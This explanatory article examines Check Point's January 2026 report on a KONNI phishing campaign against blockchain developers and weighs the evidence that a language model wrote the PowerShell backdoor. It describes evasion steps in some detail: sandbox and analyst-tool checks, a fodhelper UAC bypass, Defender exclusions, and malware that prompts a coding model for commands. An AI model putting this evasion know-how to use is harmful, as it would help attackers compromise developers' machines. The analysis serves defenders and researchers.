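# KONNI's AI-generated backdoor: Check Point's January 2026 report on attacks against blockchain developers

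## The January 2026 report and the terms needed to follow it

*KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* is a technical report on a hacking campaign against software developers. Check Point Research, the research division of the Israeli security company Check Point, published it on 22 January 2026. The attackers used phishing, which means tricking people into opening harmful files, and disguised the files as documents from blockchain projects. (A blockchain is a shared ledger, kept on many computers, that records who owns which cryptocurrency.) Opening a harmful file installed a backdoor, a program that let the attackers into the computer and kept the way in open. Check Point's researchers concluded that the backdoor's code was written by a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

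Check Point Research makes three main claims: that an AI system wrote the program, that a North Korea-linked group known as KONNI ran the campaign, and that the intended victims were developers and engineering teams with access to blockchain systems. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other two. A KONNI programmer might have written the whole program by hand, or a different group might have used a chatbot and copied KONNI's methods, and the disguised files would look just as they do in either case.

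### KONNI

Security researchers use the name KONNI for a series of attacks that they believe one group carried out. Check Point Research links the group to North Korea and says it has been spying since at least 2014, with South Korean diplomats, government offices, academics and non-governmental organisations as its usual targets. The group typically baits them with documents about politics on the Korean Peninsula. The Hacker News (2026), a trade news site, lists five other names for the group, including TA406, and mentions earlier targets in Russia, Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments that tracks breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, says KONNI is part of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence service. Unlike Check Point, the MSMT says KONNI has been active since at least 2012 and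 spies mainly on Russian officials and others connected with Russian foreign policy. Both sources say the group began with espionage and later ran some operations for money. The group also appears to have stayed active after the January report. *Konni атакует Украину через документы о мирных переговорах* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article of 29 September, reported KONNI attacks on Ukraine that used documents about peace talks.

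### How the pieces of the attack fit together

The program at the centre of the case is a backdoor, which gives an attacker continuing hidden access to a computer. A backdoor is most useful to the attacker while nobody notices it, unlike ransomware, which eventually becomes obvious because it locks a victim's files and demands payment.

KONNI's backdoor is a script in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. Administrators use PowerShell to manage large numbers of machines, and attackers like it for much the same reasons. It is already on the computer, it can change almost any setting, and its presence alone looks normal. A script is plain text and can contain comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. In most other kinds of program, comments are removed when the programmer converts the text into the form that the machine runs, but in a script they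 can remain when it reaches the victim's computer. The case for AI authorship relies heavily on these comments.

Once running, the backdoor reports to a command server, which the attackers use to receive data from infected machines and send them instructions. According to Check Point Research, KONNI's backdoor sends an identifier for the computer, its local network address, the user's name and the level of control the backdoor has gained. If the server replies with more PowerShell code, the backdoor runs it, so the attackers can decide later what they want from a given machine and write the code then. Someone who reads the backdoor's code can therefore learn what access the attackers had, but little about what they did with it.

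The attackers used lures to get the backdoor onto computers. A lure is a document or message made to look genuine so that the target opens a malicious file. The lures in this campaign resembled project proposals, describing the software's architecture, development timelines and, in some cases, budgets. The harmless-looking document came with a shortcut file, a Windows file that normally points to a program but can also carry commands and hidden data. Opening the shortcut started the infection chain, the sequence of steps that installed the backdoor.

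The attackers also used obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is hard to read or to match to known malware. Many security products search for text that appeared in earlier malware, and obfuscation breaks up that text. KONNI's version used arithmetic. Computers store letters as numbers, and the capital letter K is 75. A script can contain 100 − 30 + 5 in place of the letter and convert the result back to K when it runs. If the script does this for every character in a suspicious word, a search for that word finds nothing. Attackers used such tricks long before language models existed, so the obfuscation is not in itself a sign of AI.

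### Why a developer's computer is worth breaking into

Developers need access to the source code from which their company builds its product, the rented cloud machines on which the product runs, and various outside services. They often keep the passwords and digital tokens for all this on their own computers. One compromised developer can therefore expose cloud systems, source code and blockchain credentials, as Check Point notes in its plain-language summary of the case, *AI-Powered North Korean Konni Malware Targets Developers*. An attacker who can alter the source code may even reach the product's users.

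In a blockchain project, some of those credentials may control money directly. A cryptocurrency wallet holds the secret keys that authorise payments, and anyone who has the keys can spend the funds. There is usually no bank that can reverse the transfer.

Other attackers already look for such things. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals developers' login tokens for GitHub, which stores source code, and NPM, which distributes ready-made software components. QUIETVAULT then uses AI tools it finds on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

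North Korea also has a strong motive. MSMT puts the country's cryptocurrency thefts at $1.19 billion or more in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from a single theft at the exchange Bybit. Those totals cover all North Korean hackers, and MSMT describes other units, not KONNI, as the specialists in stealing cryptocurrency. Still, it would not be unusual for a North Korean spying group to go after money. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a study of how North Korea organises its hackers, found that nearly all of the country's groups run money-making operations, and suggested that the spying groups do so to pay for their own work.

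Check Point Research inferred from the content of the lures that KONNI wanted cryptocurrency in this campaign. The inference is reasonable, but this evidence does not prove it. The researchers did not report seeing the attackers take anything, and access to a software company is also useful for spying.

### Three ways in which AI can enter malware

People use the phrase "AI malware" for very different things. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on a collection that included programs whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in their file names. Three narrower terms are enough for the KONNI case.

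AI-generated code is code written mainly by a language model. A clear example is VoidLink, a toolkit for breaking into Linux systems. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published two days before the KONNI report, concluded that AI wrote almost all of the toolkit, probably under one person's direction. Check Point Research's *26th January* (2026), an issue of its weekly news bulletin, reported that this person had a first working version in under a week.

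AI-assisted code is code that a person wrote with some help from a language model. One example is FunkSec, a ransomware family that several researchers judge to be partly the product of a model, according to Unit 42. Unit 42 itself found seven versions built within six days in January 2025 and took that pace as a further hint of AI help. The hint is weak, since a person can also make small changes to a program and rebuild it every day. Check Point Research, however, cites FunkSec as an example of AI-generated malware. The two terms differ in how much of the code the model wrote, which nobody can measure from the finished code alone.

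Runtime AI malware is malware that queries a language model while it runs, whether a person or an AI wrote its code. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a Russian government-backed group using such a program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL poses as a tool for making images. In the background, it prompts Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for programming, over the internet to write Windows commands that will, for instance, copy the user's office documents into one folder. It runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

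It is much easier to prove that malware uses a model at runtime than that a model wrote its code. A program that queries a model must contain its requests, or some means of composing them, and a way to reach the model. Investigators can often read both in the file, which is how Google was able to name the model PROMPTSTEAL used and publish the requests word for word. If a model was used only to write the code, the file need not contain such evidence. Investigators then have only the style of the text to go on, and people can write in that style too.

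Check Point Research describes KONNI's backdoor as both AI-generated and AI-assisted. It calls the backdoor "AI-generated" in the list of findings at the top of the report. In the evidence section, it first says that the script strongly indicates "AI-assisted development" and ends by saying that an AI system generated it. In the conclusion, it refers to the "apparent use" of an AI-written backdoor. These claims differ, because AI-assisted code can also mean a chatbot's template that a programmer spent a week reworking, or a script that a programmer wrote except for the opening comment.

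Check Point Research never says that the backdoor consulted a model while running. The instructions it describes come from the attackers' command server. The same code would therefore behave the same way on a victim's computer whether a person or a model wrote it.

Not all accounts for general readers kept the hedges. Check Point said in its summary that AI in cyber attacks is no longer experimental but "operational". It added that AI-assisted malware can change faster and evade products that search for known code, although the technical report measures neither effect. The German news site heise stated the use of AI as fact in its headline, *North Korean cybercriminals are using an AI-generated PowerShell backdoor*, but wrote just below it that the backdoor "appears to be programmed by AI".

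### What the report leaves out

Check Point Research does not name the language model it believes KONNI used, and it quotes no prompt (the written request a person gives to a model). Without a prompt or records from the company that runs the model, whether AI wrote the backdoor has to be judged from how the code reads rather than from documents.

The report also identifies no confirmed victim and no stolen sum. Its evidence that the campaign reached Japan, Australia and India is that submitters associated with those countries uploaded samples to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. An upload proves only that someone had the file, and that person could have been a target, a cautious colleague or a security researcher. The researchers could not establish how the download link reached people. The Check Point Research bulletin of 26 January went further than the technical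 report by stating that the backdoors "steal credentials". A backdoor that runs any code its owners send could do that, but the technical report does not show it happening.

Check Point Research published digital fingerprints for 31 files, along with six internet domains and five network addresses, so another laboratory with access to the same files can repeat the analysis. These files are the firmest evidence in the case, and they mainly show how the attack worked. Comparing them with KONNI's older tools and lures provides evidence about who was responsible and whom they were targeting.

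Judging whether AI wrote KONNI's backdoor requires evidence from outside the case. Some of it comes from experiments in which researchers know which code a model wrote. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compared language models' scripts with real malware in PowerShell, the language KONNI used, and found that the models' scripts often differed in wording from the real ones but did the same harm. Investigations such as the one into VoidLink provide a second comparison. In that investigation, and in cases where an AI company can inspect an attacker's account, the evidence goes beyond the style of the code. Whether AI authorship makes any difference to the people under attack is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is telemetry, the records that security products send back from customers' machines.

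## What the malware samples show: the attack step by step

The files Check Point Research collected are enough to reconstruct the attack from the moment someone clicked the download link. They contain nothing about earlier events, including how that person received the link.

### The missing first step

The link led to a ZIP archive that the attackers had stored on Discord, a chat service that also stores the files its users share. This gave them free storage at a well-known company's address, which people and filters have little reason to distrust. They could have sent the link through Discord too, or by email, on a job site or through another chat service. Check Point Research writes only that the archive arrived through "an unknown vector", or route of attack.

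Some later accounts are more definite about the route. *Konni Hacker Group Escalates Attacks, Uses AI to Develop Malware Targeting Developers* (2026), a warning from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, says the attack begins with phishing emails, but the only source it cites, an article in The Hacker News, says the exact route is unknown. DigiCert (2026), a security company, wrote in its weekly digest that the lures often arrive by spear-phishing, which is phishing aimed at chosen people, usually by email. Paganini (2026), in *North Korea–linked KONNI uses AI to build stealthy malware tooling*, was more careful and quoted Check Point Research's sentence about the unknown route in full.

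Email is still a sensible guess for how the attackers reached the developers. The Hacker News describes another KONNI campaign, reported in the same month, in which the attackers posed as South Korean financial institutions and North Korean human rights organisations. They emailed links to ZIP archives that each contained a harmful shortcut file, much as in the blockchain campaign. But the group may have reached developers differently, since developers spend much of their working day on chat services and code-sharing sites. Check Point Research calls the blockchain campaign "phishing", a term that also covers attacks made through channels other than email.

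Without the original messages, there is no list of recipients to check the claim about targets against. The files would be the same whether the attackers picked a few dozen developers by name or posted the link where anyone could click on it.

### From the archive to an hourly task

The archive contained a PDF lure and a shortcut file. Opening the shortcut ran a small PowerShell program stored inside it. That program extracted a second lure, a Word document, from the shortcut, along with a compressed package of the attackers' tools.

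The attackers had scrambled both hidden files with XOR, which combines every byte (a number from 0 to 255) with the same secret number. Applying XOR again with that number restores the original. This is very weak encryption because an analyst can quickly try all 256 possible numbers, but it does stop a simple scanner from noticing that a shortcut, normally a tiny file, contains a Word document and a package of programs.

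The PowerShell program then opened the Word document, so the victim saw the project file they expected and had little reason to suspect that anything else had happened. In the background, the program unpacked four tools: the backdoor, two batch files (lists of commands that Windows runs in order) and a small program for gaining more control over the computer.

The first batch file installed the backdoor. It created a folder in a part of the disk where many ordinary programs keep their data, and moved the backdoor and the second batch file into it. It then set up a scheduled task, which is an instruction to Windows to run something at fixed times. A typical computer has many of these, because ordinary software uses them to check for updates. The attackers named theirs to look like a start-up job for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, and set it to run every hour with the user's own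 rights. The batch file then deleted itself.

Each time the task runs, it reads the backdoor from the disk, unscrambles it in memory and starts it there. The copy on the disk stays scrambled, so a security product that only scans files on the disk has no readable code to match. The arithmetic obfuscation still hides the text after unscrambling, so Check Point Research had to undo both layers to read the program.

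The hourly schedule also means that Windows starts the backdoor again at the next run if something closes it or the user restarts the computer. To avoid running several copies at once, the backdoor sets a marker in Windows when it starts, and a new copy that finds the marker should shut down. The marker's name includes a project identifier, a long string of letters and digits. This identifier was the same in every sample Check Point Research analysed from the campaign, which is good evidence that the samples have a common origin. A comment about the identifier is also the researchers' main evidence that an AI wrote the script.

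### What the backdoor does once it runs

Before doing anything else, the backdoor checks whether someone is studying it. Security companies run suspicious files in sandboxes, which are isolated, often simulated computers where malware can do no damage. A sandbox often has less memory and fewer processors than a real machine, so the backdoor requires a minimum level of hardware. It also watches for mouse movement and waits for a certain number of clicks, because an automated sandbox may have no human user. It then looks for programs that analysts use, such as IDA, which helps people read compiled software, and Wireshark, which records network traffic. The backdoor stops at once if the computer fails any of these checks. Otherwise, it keeps looking for the analysts' programs for as long as it runs.

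This last check could also have kept the backdoor from running on the developers' machines it was meant for, because software engineers use Wireshark and Procmon, another program on the list, to find faults in their own products. An engineer with either program open would presumably have been safe until closing it. The attackers may have accepted this, or they may have copied a standard list of forbidden programs without thinking about who their targets were.

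If the computer passes, the backdoor creates an identifier for it from the motherboard's serial number and another number that identifies the machine. It joins the two and puts the result through SHA-256, a standard function that always turns the same input into the same string of 64 characters. The backdoor keeps the first 16 characters, which allow about 18 billion billion identifiers, so two victims will practically never share one. Because both numbers belong to the machine and not to its copy of Windows, the attackers could probably recognise a computer even after its owner had reinstalled Windows. The backdoor also adds a label for the campaign, which according to Check Point Research lets the attackers tell victims of different campaigns apart.

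What happens next depends on how much control the backdoor has. Windows gives programs different levels of rights, and the backdoor distinguishes three.

If the backdoor has only an ordinary user's rights, it tries to gain administrator rights. Windows normally asks for approval before giving a program these rights, a feature called User Account Control (UAC). A few of Windows' own programs, including fodhelper, are exempt. The backdoor changes a setting so that fodhelper starts a small program written by the attackers and passes on its rights without a prompt. The small program then turns off the approval prompts for administrators. MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that Windows allows some programs to gain these rights without a prompt unless UAC is at its highest setting. The user normally also has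 to belong to the computer's administrators group, as developers often do because they install so much software.

Once it has administrator rights, the backdoor deletes the small program, which it no longer needs. It then sets Microsoft Defender, the antivirus built into Windows, to ignore the whole area of the disk that contains the attackers' folder. This exemption is much wider than the backdoor needs, and it would also cover any tools the attackers put there later. The second batch file then replaces the hourly task with one that runs with higher rights, so the backdoor does not have to repeat the fodhelper trick.

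The highest level, System, belongs to Windows itself. If the backdoor has System rights, it installs SimpleHelp, a legitimate product that support staff use to view and operate other people's computers remotely. Check Point Research takes this as a sign that the attackers wanted lasting, hands-on access in addition to the backdoor. That interpretation is fair, since a support tool is of little use to someone who only wants to copy a few files and leave. SimpleHelp also helps the attackers because it is ordinary commercial software, which security products cannot simply treat as malicious.

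Check Point Research does not explain how the backdoor gets from administrator rights to System rights, though the replacement task is the most likely way. In its analysis of the later samples, SimpleHelp is installed only on machines where the backdoor already has System rights. Press summaries tended to leave out this condition. ThaiCERT, for instance, says the malware gains higher rights and then installs SimpleHelp, which it calls the main channel for remote access and for taking data out. Check Point Research's analysis gives no example of data leaving through SimpleHelp.

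### Why the backdoor has to imitate a web browser

The backdoor next contacts its command server, which first sends back a page containing JavaScript. A web browser would run this code automatically, decrypting a value and storing it as a cookie. The server only responds further to requests that include the cookie. The backdoor is not a browser, so it downloads the same decryption code, calculates the value itself and sends the cookie with its later requests.

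The simplest explanation for the browser check is that the company hosting the server added it, since it would be strange for attackers to add one themselves and then write code to get past it. Check Point Research does not name the host, but the domains it lists point to InfinityFree, a free web-hosting company. InfinityFree's *Why isn't API access working on my website?* explains that the company puts a browser check on all free accounts, but not paid ones, to keep out malicious bots and save its limited resources. In *Strange HTML Response with AES Script When Calling My PHP API*, a thread on the company's support forum, a customer posted the page that the check produces. The page has the same kind of decryption and the same cookie name as the check in Check Point Research's analysis.

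Five of the six domains on Check Point Research's list also belong to InfinityFree's range. Free hosts usually give customers a name under an address that the host owns, and these five domains have that form. The customer's site in the forum thread is under one of the five shared addresses, and *Bingbot Unable to Crawl My MediaWiki Site Due to JavaScript Redirect*, another thread on the same forum, concerns a site under a second. URLert, an automated website classifier, lists InfinityFree as the operator of the other three. The sixth domain may also belong to InfinityFree, but this is unconfirmed.

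The match between the cookie and the addresses strongly suggests that the attackers ran their server from a free InfinityFree account, but this is still an inference. The check alone would not have identified the company. In *Anti-bot filter blocking API calls from mobile app (non-JS clients)*, a customer of another free host, ProFreeHost, describes a very similar puzzle that turned away requests from PowerShell. Check Point Research also does not say which of its six domains acted as the command server or whether any had another use.

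A free hosting account leaves no payment to trace, and its low limits hardly matter to a backdoor that sends a few lines of text at a time. The shared addresses may also help the attackers, because a company that blocks one entirely also blocks every innocent website under it. But the host can close the account at any time. A well-funded state group could afford better, so the choice is better evidence of how disposable the attackers considered the server than of their skill.

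Once past the check, the backdoor sends the computer's details to the server and runs any PowerShell code the server returns. It runs this code in the background, so a long job does not stop it from contacting the server again. Check Point Research found that it checks for new instructions at randomised intervals, although the note at the top of the script gives a fixed interval of 13 minutes. Random timing helps an attacker because contact at fixed intervals is easy to spot in network traffic logs.

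### The version from October 2025

An earlier version of the attack appeared on VirusTotal in October 2025. Comparing it with the later samples gives some idea of how the attackers developed their tools.

| | October 2025 samples | Later samples |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | An obfuscated PowerShell script | A shortcut file with a PowerShell program inside |
| Where the other files come from | The attackers' server | The shortcut file itself |
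| Installation | A launcher and two batch files, each with its own job | A single batch file |
| Delivery of SimpleHelp | A separate program downloads and starts it | The backdoor installs it if it has System rights |

The separate program in the October version had a name that suggests a OneDrive updater. The later samples don't include it, but their batch file still tries to start it. Windows doesn't find the program and goes on to the next command, so the mistake doesn't disrupt the attack. The leftover command shows that the later batch file is a revision of the older scripts. Someone merged them, moved the SimpleHelp installation elsewhere and forgot to remove this line.

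An AI system or a person in a hurry could have merged the scripts. Programmers often leave dead lines behind, and a language model asked to combine several scripts may well keep a line because nobody told it that the program was gone. The leftover line therefore doesn't help determine who wrote the code. It does weaken the idea that a model produced the whole attack from scratch in response to a single request, since at least the installation scripts were built from earlier ones.

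The October script needed a server to be online during installation, and its downloads could attract attention. The later shortcut contains everything needed to install the backdoor, so it doesn't contact a server during installation. The drawback for the attackers is that anyone who obtains the shortcut also gets the complete set of tools, even after the server is gone.

The October version also had a PowerShell backdoor, and its first script used the same arithmetic obfuscation. Check Point Research does not say whether that backdoor contained the comments that suggest AI authorship, so it is hard to date the change in KONNI's methods that the researchers describe. If the comments were already there in October, the group had been using AI for at least three months before the report. Otherwise, someone rewrote the backdoor later and kept much of the installation procedure.

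### Most of the steps are years old

Check Point's plain-language summary says that AI did not bring entirely new attack techniques to this campaign and that the delivery methods are familiar. The fodhelper trick, for example, became public on 12 May 2017, according to Rapid7's *Windows UAC Protection Bypass (Via FodHelper Registry Key)*, a page about a ready-made tool that performs it. *Bypass UAC via Fodhelper.exe* (Anhaus, 2019) provided a rule for detecting it by October 2019. MITRE ATT&CK lists several users of the trick, including the hacking group Earth Lusca and the malware families Raspberry Robin and Saint Bot.

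The other steps closely resemble KONNI's earlier methods. KONNI is also the name of an older remote-access program that researchers believe North Korean hackers have used since at least 2014. According to MITRE's page on that program, it used PowerShell to download parts of itself, placed a shortcut so that it would start again, posed as a genuine Windows service and could delete files. *Analysis of Konni RAT*, published by the security company Cyfirma in March 2025, describes a multi-stage attack that combined batch files, PowerShell and VBScript, another Windows scripting language. The October 2025 samples use the same three kinds of script.

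The new backdoor looks less capable than the older KONNI malware in one respect. According to MITRE's catalogue, the older malware could bypass UAC even at its highest setting, where Windows always asks the user. One method borrowed another program's elevated rights, and a second exploited the way Windows programs call on one another. The fodhelper trick is cruder, and any programmer can find it described online. If KONNI did use a language model here, the group did not get a stronger UAC bypass from it than it already had.

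The browser puzzle is the least routine part of the backdoor, because the program has to reproduce a calculation that the host designed for browsers. The host sends every visitor the decryption code and all the necessary values, though, so the programmer only has to follow the steps in the page. A chatbot could help, but a competent programmer could do it alone in an afternoon or so.

### How much evidence there is

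Check Point Research published fingerprints for 31 files: five ZIP archives, seven shortcut files, two compressed packages, 14 scripts and three executable programs. A fingerprint, or hash, is a string that a standard function calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint, so other researchers can use the list to confirm that they have exactly the same files, but not to detect copies that the attackers have altered. The report also lists six domains and five IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet), but does not describe the role of any of them.

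The 31 files may represent only a handful of distinct versions of the attack. A single run of the later version involves seven files of the kinds listed: an archive, a shortcut, a package, the backdoor, two batch files and a small program. The October version adds several scripts of its own. The list has more shortcuts than packages, although every shortcut in the later version contains a package. The attackers may have used several lures to deliver the same tools, or the researchers may have listed only some of the packages.

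We also can't infer from the numbers how many people the attackers reached, because they could have sent one archive to a single developer or to ten thousand. Counting victims would require records from the command server, reports from affected companies or telemetry from security products, and Check Point Research's report includes none of these.

None of the backdoor functions that Check Point describes searches for a cryptocurrency wallet, a password or source code. The lures are the only part of the published account of the attack that is specific to blockchain developers, and the same backdoor would work just as well on a diplomat's computer.

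Any theft would have happened through SimpleHelp or through code that the server sent later. Paganini writes that the backdoor enables "data exfiltration" (taking data from a victim's computer), but Check Point Research describes it sending only a few details about the computer and its user on its own. The published files don't include any later commands the attackers may have sent. Discord may still have a count of the archive's downloads, and the web host may still have logs of the computers that contacted the server.

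## What the code's comments show about AI authorship

Check Point Research bases its claim of AI authorship on three features of the decoded backdoor. The script opens with a polished description in plain English. The code below it is divided into tidy sections, each with its own task. One line has the comment "# <– your permanent project UUID". The UUID (universally unique identifier) here is the project identifier that all the campaign's samples share.

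### The argument from three features

The researchers say such a description is unusual both in the cheap malware that many criminals share and in the tools of state-backed groups. They associate the tidy sections with modern software engineering rather than the improvised way people usually write malware. But they concede that clean structure and comments are not enough to establish that an AI wrote the code, so their case depends mostly on the line about the UUID.

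Language models often write code for someone whose details they don't have, so they put in a placeholder value with a note on what should replace it. The UUID comment reads like one of these notes because it uses the word "your". A programmer making a private note would more naturally write "project UUID" or "don't change this". Check Point Research calls the phrasing highly characteristic of a language model and adds that such comments are common in "AI-produced scripts and tutorials". If "tutorials" here includes ones written by people, the researchers have named another possible source for the comment.

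KONNI's comment also differs from an ordinary placeholder note because the value it refers to is a working identifier that the backdoor uses to avoid running twice. Either someone replaced the placeholder and left the note, or the model supplied a usable identifier from the start.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often models write such comments than human malware authors do, and Check Point Research gives no figures for either. Suppose, for illustration, that models write a quarter of new malicious PowerShell scripts. If the comment is ten times as common in those scripts as in the rest, finding it raises the chance of AI authorship from 25% to about 77%. If it is only twice as common, the chance rises to 40%.

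The other two features are weaker evidence of AI authorship than they seem. People who document their code carefully also tend to organise it carefully, and so do language models. Once we know the script has a polished description, its tidy sections add little evidence about who wrote it.

### How comments survive obfuscation

The way the attackers hid their code helps explain why explanatory comments remained in it. When the script runs, it turns the sums back into characters, joins these into several long variables and picks out pieces to rebuild the program. It then passes the result to Invoke-Expression, a PowerShell command that runs text as code. A tool that encodes a script this way can work character by character, without separating code from comments. The comments are rebuilt along with the code, and PowerShell skips them as usual.

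Check Point Research does not explain how the comments survived, so this is only the likely route. If so, nobody deleted them before encoding the script. The attackers may not have cared, since the encoding hid the words from scanners and the victim would never see the script. Other analysts have found comments under similar layers of encoding. Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who has unpacked malware and found scripts full of Russian comments or emojis.

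Any laboratory with the file can decode it and check that the comments exist. Finding out where they came from is much harder.

### Other ways the comments could have got there

The attackers may have copied part of the script from a tutorial or a public project. Similar wording is common in ordinary documentation. Unity's *Set up a Common Configuration*, a help page for game developers, includes a command containing "<your-project-id>". Chilkat's *Bluzone Get Project Details*, a sample PowerShell script, has explanatory comments and the placeholder "YOUR_API_KEY_HERE". Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at the company HUMAN Security, described how malware authors copy such material in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, an interview published in November by Zorz (2026). Kaye still finds example code from the internet in malware, often with placeholder names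 such as "MyWindowClass", and notes that attackers may have copied it by hand or got it through a chatbot.

Copying by hand would not involve AI unless a model had written the tutorial. But "permanent project UUID" is more specific than the usual placeholder. Searching public code for that exact phrase would be an easy test, and Check Point Research does not report doing this.

A tidy human programmer could also have written all of it. PowerShell has a standard format for help text, and before ChatGPT existed, people who published PowerShell attack tools often wrote long descriptions that included the author's name and the licence. But they were writing for strangers, and KONNI presumably was not. The word "your" would make sense if one member of the group wrote the backdoor for colleagues who ran the campaigns. This division of work is plausible because the backdoor contains a label that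 someone has to set for each campaign.

The comments are in English, which counts somewhat against this explanation. North Korean programmers writing for one another might be expected to use Korean, although programmers all over the world write comments in English. English is also to be expected in text copied from an international website and common in a chatbot's code, so it isn't evidence for one of those sources over the other.

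A bigger problem for the claim that the backdoor is AI-generated is that a person may have written it and used a model to clean it up. A model asked to make a working script neater and easier to reuse could well add a description, divide the code into sections and label the value that the next user should set. All three features would then come from the model, even though a person had written the attack itself. The features do not distinguish this kind of AI-assisted code from a script that a model wrote from scratch.

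The lines that Check Point Research quotes from the backdoor's opening description mention only that it runs one copy at a time and sends information about the system. They leave out the search for analysts' tools, the attempt to gain administrator rights and the ability to run whatever code the server returns. The marker that prevents a second copy from running also has a harmless name, beginning with "SysInfoProject". These details give a small reason to suspect that the backdoor began as a harmless monitoring script. Someone may have asked a chatbot for one and added the rest later, or adapted an ordinary monitoring tool. The attackers may also have chosen bland words on purpose.

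IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes Slopoly, another PowerShell backdoor, which criminals used on a company's server in early 2026. IBM's analysts judged from its variable names that the model had written it to be malicious, and that any safeguards against this had failed. Check Point Research does not report similar evidence about what KONNI asked the model to write.

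Finally, there is no evidence that someone planted the comment to mislead investigators, though doing so would take only a few seconds and need no AI. It is also hard to see what KONNI would gain, apart from perhaps looking less skilled than it is. Carelessness is a simpler explanation for a leftover comment, whether a model wrote it or the attackers copied it.

### The comment about 13 minutes

According to the opening description, the script "sends system info via HTTP GET every 13 minutes". HTTP is the set of rules browsers and websites use to exchange data. A GET request normally puts any details in the address, while a POST request sends them in the body of the message. Check Point Research writes that the backdoor checks for commands at randomised intervals, and a figure caption refers to a "Post request" to the command server. Both the timing and the type of request therefore seem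 to differ from the description.

Someone may have changed the code later without updating the comment. Programmers often do this, and the same attackers left a call to a missing program in their installation script. If that happened here, the backdoor we have is a revised version of the code the comment originally described, and either a person or a model could have made the changes.

The backdoor may instead have two functions, one that reports on the computer every 13 minutes and another that requests commands at random times. Slopoly works in a similar way. According to IBM, it reports to its server every 30 seconds and requests a new command every 50 seconds. The analysis of KONNI's backdoor fits this explanation less well, because it describes the server's commands as replies to the messages that carry the computer's details. Two functions are still possible, since a program can receive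 commands in more than one way.

The description could also have been wrong from the start. The comments in Slopoly call it "polymorphic", which means able to rewrite its own code, but IBM found that it can't do this. It also contains an unused function named Jitter, a term for random variation in timing. IBM's analysts treat the exaggerated description as a strong sign that a language model was used, and think the unused function may be left over from repeated prompting. An inaccurate comment in KONNI's script might have a similar origin, but people write inaccurate comments too.

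There may be no mismatch, since the intervals could vary around an average of 13 minutes and whoever wrote the caption may have used "post" loosely to mean "send". Reading the full decoded script or recording the backdoor's traffic for a few hours would settle most of this, but Check Point Research published only excerpts of the script and does not discuss the difference. For now, the 13-minute comment is not evidence for or against AI authorship, but it does show that the description is an unreliable guide to the code as the researchers found it.

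### From "AI-assisted" to "AI-powered"

The claim grows stronger within Check Point Research's technical report and again in Check Point's summary. The table starts with the most cautious version.

| Where | Wording | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report, start of the evidence | "strongly indicates AI-assisted development" | An inference that a model helped in some way |
| Technical report, end of the evidence | The features "strongly suggest" that an AI system generated the backdoor | The model produced the program itself |
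| Technical report, key findings | "AI-generated PowerShell backdoor" | The inference becomes a plain fact |
| Technical report, title | KONNI "adopts AI" to generate "backdoors" | A single program becomes a practice of the group |
| Summary, text | AI in cyber attacks is "operational" | One case supports a claim about attackers in general |
| Summary, headline | "AI-Powered" malware | AI seems to be part of how the malware works |

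Between the first two rows, the researchers present no evidence that the model did more than assist. After describing the UUID comment, they list all three features together as strong support, including the two they had just called insufficient. They hedge in their conclusion, but long after the title and key findings, which most readers will see first.

"AI-powered" is the most misleading of these phrases because it suggests malware that uses AI while it runs, which the backdoor is not known to do. "Operational" is easier to defend as a remark about attackers in general, since PROMPTSTEAL was already querying a model during attacks in 2025. The KONNI case adds little support for that remark, because the use of AI is inferred from style. The summary also says the backdoor demonstrates how AI speeds up malware development. The technical report says only that AI suggests "an effort to accelerate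 development", and neither document measures how long the work took.

The summary leaves out all the evidence from the comments, so readers who rely on it can't judge the claim. TechRadar's *More AI malware has been found* relied largely on the summary. It repeated "AI-generated" without the evidence or the researchers' concession, and added that such malware evades older detection methods "with ease". ThaiCERT stayed closer to the first row of the table, writing that evidence suggested the attackers had AI assistance.

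### How other analysts read such comments

Analysts had inferred AI authorship from code comments before 2026. BetaNews' *Attackers use GenAI to write malicious code* reports that HP analysts found signs of it in malware aimed at French speakers: the scripts' structure, comments explaining every line, and function and variable names in the attackers' own language. HP's Patrick Schläpfer called the finding significant because there had been much speculation about attackers using AI but little evidence.

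Kaye's view in the November interview is similar. She looks for comments that describe each function in the same format, sometimes with emojis, and says malware authors would not normally write them. She also warns that some such code is not AI-generated. As far as she knows, she has not taken apart any malware written fully by AI, which she compares to VoidLink, in her current job. Her impressions come from scripts that look AI-written, and an analyst in that position may never find out whether a guess was right.

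Others are more confident. Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher at Expel, told Scholes that he had identified the exact model behind a state-backed group's code, partly from the code's many emojis. The article does not explain how he confirmed the match. In *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, Trent (2026) writes that comments in a model's style are becoming reliable signs of an attack by an autonomous AI agent, a model that plans and carries out steps by itself. He means comments that explain why the agent chose a target or took a particular step. The published comments from KONNI's script contain no such reasoning and no emojis.

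Some cases offer clues that are harder to explain without a model. In May 2026 Google's analysts examined a criminal group's program for exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker. *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the program contained explanatory notes and an invented severity score for the flaw. Such scores normally come from people who assess known flaws, and a criminal would have little reason to make one up. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and weaponize the flaw (SiliconANGLE, 2026). KONNI's script contains no such score. Its closest equivalent is the UUID comment, which a person could more easily have written or copied.

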